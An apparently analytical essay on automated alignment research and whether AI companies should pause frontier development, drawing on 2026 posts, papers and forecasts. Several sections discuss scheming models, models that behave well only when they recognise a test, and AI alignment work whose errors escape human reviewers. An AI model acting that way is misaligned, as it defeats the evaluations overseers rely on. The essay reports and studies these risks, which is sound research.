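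An earlier result is a reason for caution. In April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work out how a weak model could best supervise the training of a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, two human researchers had scored 0.23 after a week, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains then vanished in production.

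These experiments show that AI can already do some useful alignment research. They are much weaker evidence that such research needs ever newer models. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the most capable models, and the small models it repaired are available to anyone. Anthropic has also released the software that ran the agents, so an outside group could repeat the main experiment with open models and a paid account. Only the work on the early version of Opus 4.8 needed a frontier company's cooperation.

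### Errors that reviewers might miss

Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure. The harder part of automated alignment is deciding whether a new, more capable model is safe to use, and no benchmark settles that. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI systems doing alignment research could get this judgement badly wrong even if none of them is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal.

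Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. An AI trained on people's approval of its answers to such questions learns to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes no human colleague would make. One example they give is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

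Another such task is combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that a scheming model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and misleads them all, the chance is at least 10%. Copies of one AI model share training and blind spots, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

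Bowkis and colleagues share Barten and Meindertsma's worry about trial and error, since researchers might discover a mistake by releasing a misaligned superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to break hard judgements into easier pieces. They want research on both and do not call for an end to automated alignment.

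Their argument is about future systems, and they have not measured how often such errors would get past reviewers. It is compatible with the fellowship study, which Chen and colleagues limit to work that benchmarks or automated audits can score. But it means that success on benchmarks is weak evidence for the step the companies' plans depend on.

### Whether alignment or capabilities would speed up first

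Joe Carlsmith made the most careful case for trying anyway in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which he published in April 2025 while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. When he announced in November that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore called him a sellout.

Carlsmith starts by arguing that an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to build safely than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do that job too. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could build the AI researcher first and use its help to align the superintelligence. He answers the complaint that companies want AI to do their alignment homework by noting that people rarely object to AI doing "our cancer research homework", though he accepts that alignment is different in some ways.

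For the plan to work, people first have to be able to evaluate the research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical work, where experiments can contradict a bad idea. He worries more about conceptual work, such as judging an overall safety strategy, where people can only think and argue. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. Developers also have to prevent scheming, or else get reliable work out of AI systems that may be scheming, which he says "should scare us". Finally, they have to give the work enough computing power, effort and time.

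He thinks there is "a real shot" at all this, but that failure at any stage is worryingly plausible. He doubts the world will manage a long pause, which is one reason he wants automation to succeed. But he says holding back capabilities remains extremely important even if automation succeeds, because a frantic burst of alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

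Lermen, a researcher at MATS, explains why that burst might come too late. An automated researcher can improve a model's coding or mathematics by trying things until a score goes up, and a model can't fake a correct answer. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

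Capability gains might also feed on themselves. In Lermen's simple model, an AI's research ability C improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

Here C₀ is the starting ability and k sets the speed of growth. Ability grows exponentially unless shortages of chips, data or new ideas slow it. Human reviewers would not keep up. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 full-time reviewers could read about 100 million words. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since reviewers don't need to read every thought behind a result, but people would still need another AI they trust to summarize so much work.

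Carlsmith gives some reason for optimism, since bad evaluation also slows capability research and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The fellowship study also shows that parts of alignment have usable scores. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults may appear only after days of autonomous work, which would slow experiments. They also share the concern that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

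Existing models can already do the alignment research that people can check best, and they could keep doing it during a pause. A stronger model would be most useful for conceptual work, where its mistakes would be hardest to catch. It might help people find those mistakes, as Carlsmith hopes, but researchers can test methods for this on existing models.

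## Whether the promise changes how fast companies build

AI companies keep training stronger models, although they could use only their existing ones for alignment research. Pause advocates argue that the promise of automated alignment helps companies do this. If they are right, a company that could not make the promise would find it harder to continue and would probably build more slowly.

A company needs researchers who will work for it, investors who will fund it and governments that will leave it alone. Campaigners would have to show that the promise won over some of these people. The best evidence would be internal records showing that doubters agreed to a training run because someone had assured them that AI would do the alignment work. Without such records, outsiders can compare companies that make the promise with companies that don't, or see what happens when a company breaks it.

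Comparing companies does little to support the campaigners' argument. PauseAI complained in its early flyer that DeepMind had published no strategy, but Google still built frontier models.

Money and competition are a simpler explanation for how fast companies build. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and put its potential market at $30 trillion. He thinks a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation works by changing what the market rewards. Many people in the industry also believe that an American pause would give China the lead. If these pressures explain the race, companies would keep racing whatever anyone promised about alignment.

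The promise could still matter for hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A company that admitted it had no idea how to align its next model would presumably struggle to hire such people. But responsible practices include much more than automated alignment, and the argument is weaker for companies whose recruits don't join because of safety.

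### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team comes closest to a test of what happens when a company breaks the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the planned four years, when both leaders left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. That month, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that its compute had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

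OpenAI had set no yearly schedule for the pledge, so until then it could have said most of the compute was still to come. It said other research groups would take over the work.

If OpenAI had needed a properly funded alignment programme to keep scaling, it should have run into trouble at this point. It lost some senior staff, but investors kept funding it and it kept training more capable models. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not have to keep the promise. It is weaker evidence that making the promise had no effect, because OpenAI disbanded the team but kept the idea of automated alignment. Leike also took the idea to Anthropic, where he said his new team's work would include automated alignment research.

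A campaigner could reply that the announcement itself helps the company, whether or not the company keeps its promise. That fits the events, but outsiders can't test this theory by watching what the company does, because the promise is supposed to sustain scaling equally well either way.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post called "When AI builds itself". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the company argued that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of new code in its codebase, and that the world had no tools to deliberately pace this acceleration. The company also wanted governments and developers to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work. Many news outlets reported this as a call for a pause.

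Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published a post on the company's plans. They proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown "when needed", and restated OpenAI's goal to "build an automated AI researcher". This 2026 goal is broader than the narrow system for alignment research that OpenAI described in 2022. A system that can do AI research in general can make models more capable as well as safer.

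ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that neither company had asked anyone to stop. ControlAI thinks the vagueness is deliberate, since it lets a company sound worried to people who fear AI and ambitious to investors without committing to anything. Its best evidence is a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it".

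ControlAI was right about what the posts said. Its account of the motive behind them is harder to establish, because a company that sincerely wanted a coordinated slowdown but refused to stop alone might have written the same posts. Outsiders can check ControlAI's two predictions, that the companies would change little in practice and that Amodei might speak less often against a pause.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

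The signatories wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This supports the rival explanation, though that explanation is also convenient for people whose employers are racing. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and few people have more influence over how fast their companies build. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, also signed, but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

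In September Amodei went further. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were divided, and China called the appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Anthropic committed to the first proposal and has since begun working with such evaluators, so ControlAI's first prediction was not entirely right.

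On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains most of its abilities. He said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

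The six-week delay probably slows AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. For the same reason, the delay probably sets Anthropic back much less than six weeks in the race.

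Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The group expects that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. A waiting period has more effect than the training delay, which happens only once, because it interrupts recursive self-improvement each time a company builds a better model. All these estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

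A LessWrong commenter responded to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) by asking whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need the compute for the next stage anyway. Another commenter thought a fake pause would tempt an employee to blow the whistle. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up for a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them report whether the run had been ready to start in November.

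Amodei also made the most direct statement so far about why Anthropic keeps building. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means this, a belief about safety does sustain Anthropic's scaling, as the licence claim requires. But he was talking about safe AI in general, and a sincere belief is different from an excuse. The remark also included no test for deciding when the belief is wrong. Lifland thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

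ControlAI's second prediction did poorly, since Amodei had publicly rejected a pause again. A week later he sounded more open to one. Betz (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is close to the binding treaty that da Rui and Fournes want, but PauseAI is campaigning for that treaty, while Amodei gives its absence as a reason to continue.

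Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices. He says this works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If he is right, a company's promise of safety can speed up the race towards superintelligence even when the company is sincere.

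### Spending a lead on alignment

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the best defence of continuing in his October 2026 essay "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals race on, that their worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others won't. PauseAI's demand for a treaty is different, but Holly Elmore's view that it is wrong to work for the companies fits the part about employees.

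Alexander calls a global pause his first choice, but he doubts that it will happen and thinks that many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones without a pause. He wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

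Under Plan C, the careful companies would have very advanced AI to help with alignment research, but only as much time as their lead allowed. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Amodei's description of the race implies a lead of a few months at best over American rivals, and 6 to 12 months over Chinese companies. Lifland does not think people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If these estimates are roughly right, AI would have to do years of alignment research in weeks or months, and people would have to check the results just as quickly.

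Amodei denies that his strategy, the Race to the Top, means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it does, but also gives reasons in the company's favour. Commercial success brings influence over policy, for example, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Buterin objects that Plan C in practice means accelerating. He applies a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by this standard because most companies can convince themselves that they are the careful one. If they all race to stay ahead of the careless, the race gets faster and no company gains a lead it could use.

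*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's answer. He says his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies, but if both fail, the better side should not surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replies with comparisons in which the better side is also dangerous. In one, citizens learn that drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, so they raise a militia to overthrow it first and promise to restore democracy afterwards.

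Pace's comparison is closer on the most important point, which is that Plan C requires the careful company to build the dangerous system. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and deterrence works while they stay unused. But Alexander is right that a company that dislikes the race still has to decide what to do once its rivals have refused to stop. The right choice depends on how much safer the company is than its rivals and on whether stopping could change their minds.

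Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for this. He doubts that asking companies to stop much harms preparations for that outcome. He suspects, though he is unsure, that reasonable versions of the request help even if a pause fails.

### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who helped invent the debate method, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals did not pause in response, it would resume training.

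The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It could then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the terms.

Irving doesn't think it is easier for a company to promise to pause if its rivals do than to pause first, even though the promise requires no change until the rivals agree. To keep the promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, or would stop if it did, and he says companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. A company that pauses first can start with a decision about its own work.

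Anthropic's delay has some of these features, since the company stopped one large run and moved staff to safety work. But Amodei justified it by Anthropic's own standards and scheduled the run for January at the earliest. In Irving's version, the next step depends on how rivals respond.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if a company continues, 60% if it stops and its rivals race on, and 10% under a global pause. Suppose also that continuing has no chance of bringing about a global pause, while stopping has a chance p of doing so. The risk if the company stops is then:

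10% × p + 60% × (1 − p) = 60% − 50% × p

This is below 50% only when p is more than 20%. In general, with C as the risk if the company continues, S as the risk if it stops and rivals race on, and G as the risk under a global pause, stopping is better when:

p > (S − C) / (S − G)

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Case | C | S | G | Chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
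| Starting case | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| The company resumes if nobody follows, having lost little ground | 50% | 52% | 10% | about 5% |
| A global pause is less safe than hoped | 50% | 60% | 30% | about 33% |
| Continuing has a 10% chance of leading to a global pause | 46% | 60% | 10% | 28% |
| The company is much safer than its rivals | 20% | 40% | 10% | about 67% |

The second row shows why Irving's proposal is harder to reject than a permanent halt. If the attempt fails, the company returns to the race slightly behind, so even a small chance of success can justify the attempt. This advantage shrinks if rivals wait because they expect the company to give up soon.

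The values of C and S in the last row come from one of the commenters on Anthropic's delay. The commenter imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if someone else does, and concluded that stopping alone is a bad bet. On those numbers it usually is, but the result depends on how safe the company thinks it is. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. A company that believed this would think continuing safer than the global pause in the table, and would not stop at any value of p. Governments and the public therefore have good reason not to rely on a company's own estimate of the risk.

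Nobody has a good estimate of p. OpenAI delayed training runs in the summer, but it did so after a security incident of its own, so the delay is little evidence of whether one company would follow another's example. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top gives some reason for hope, since he says rivals "become much more interested" in a practice once a few recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. A rival would have to give up far more to copy a training pause than to copy most such practices. Still, if Anthropic's example is as influential as Amodei believes, he has a stronger reason than most to try Irving's version.
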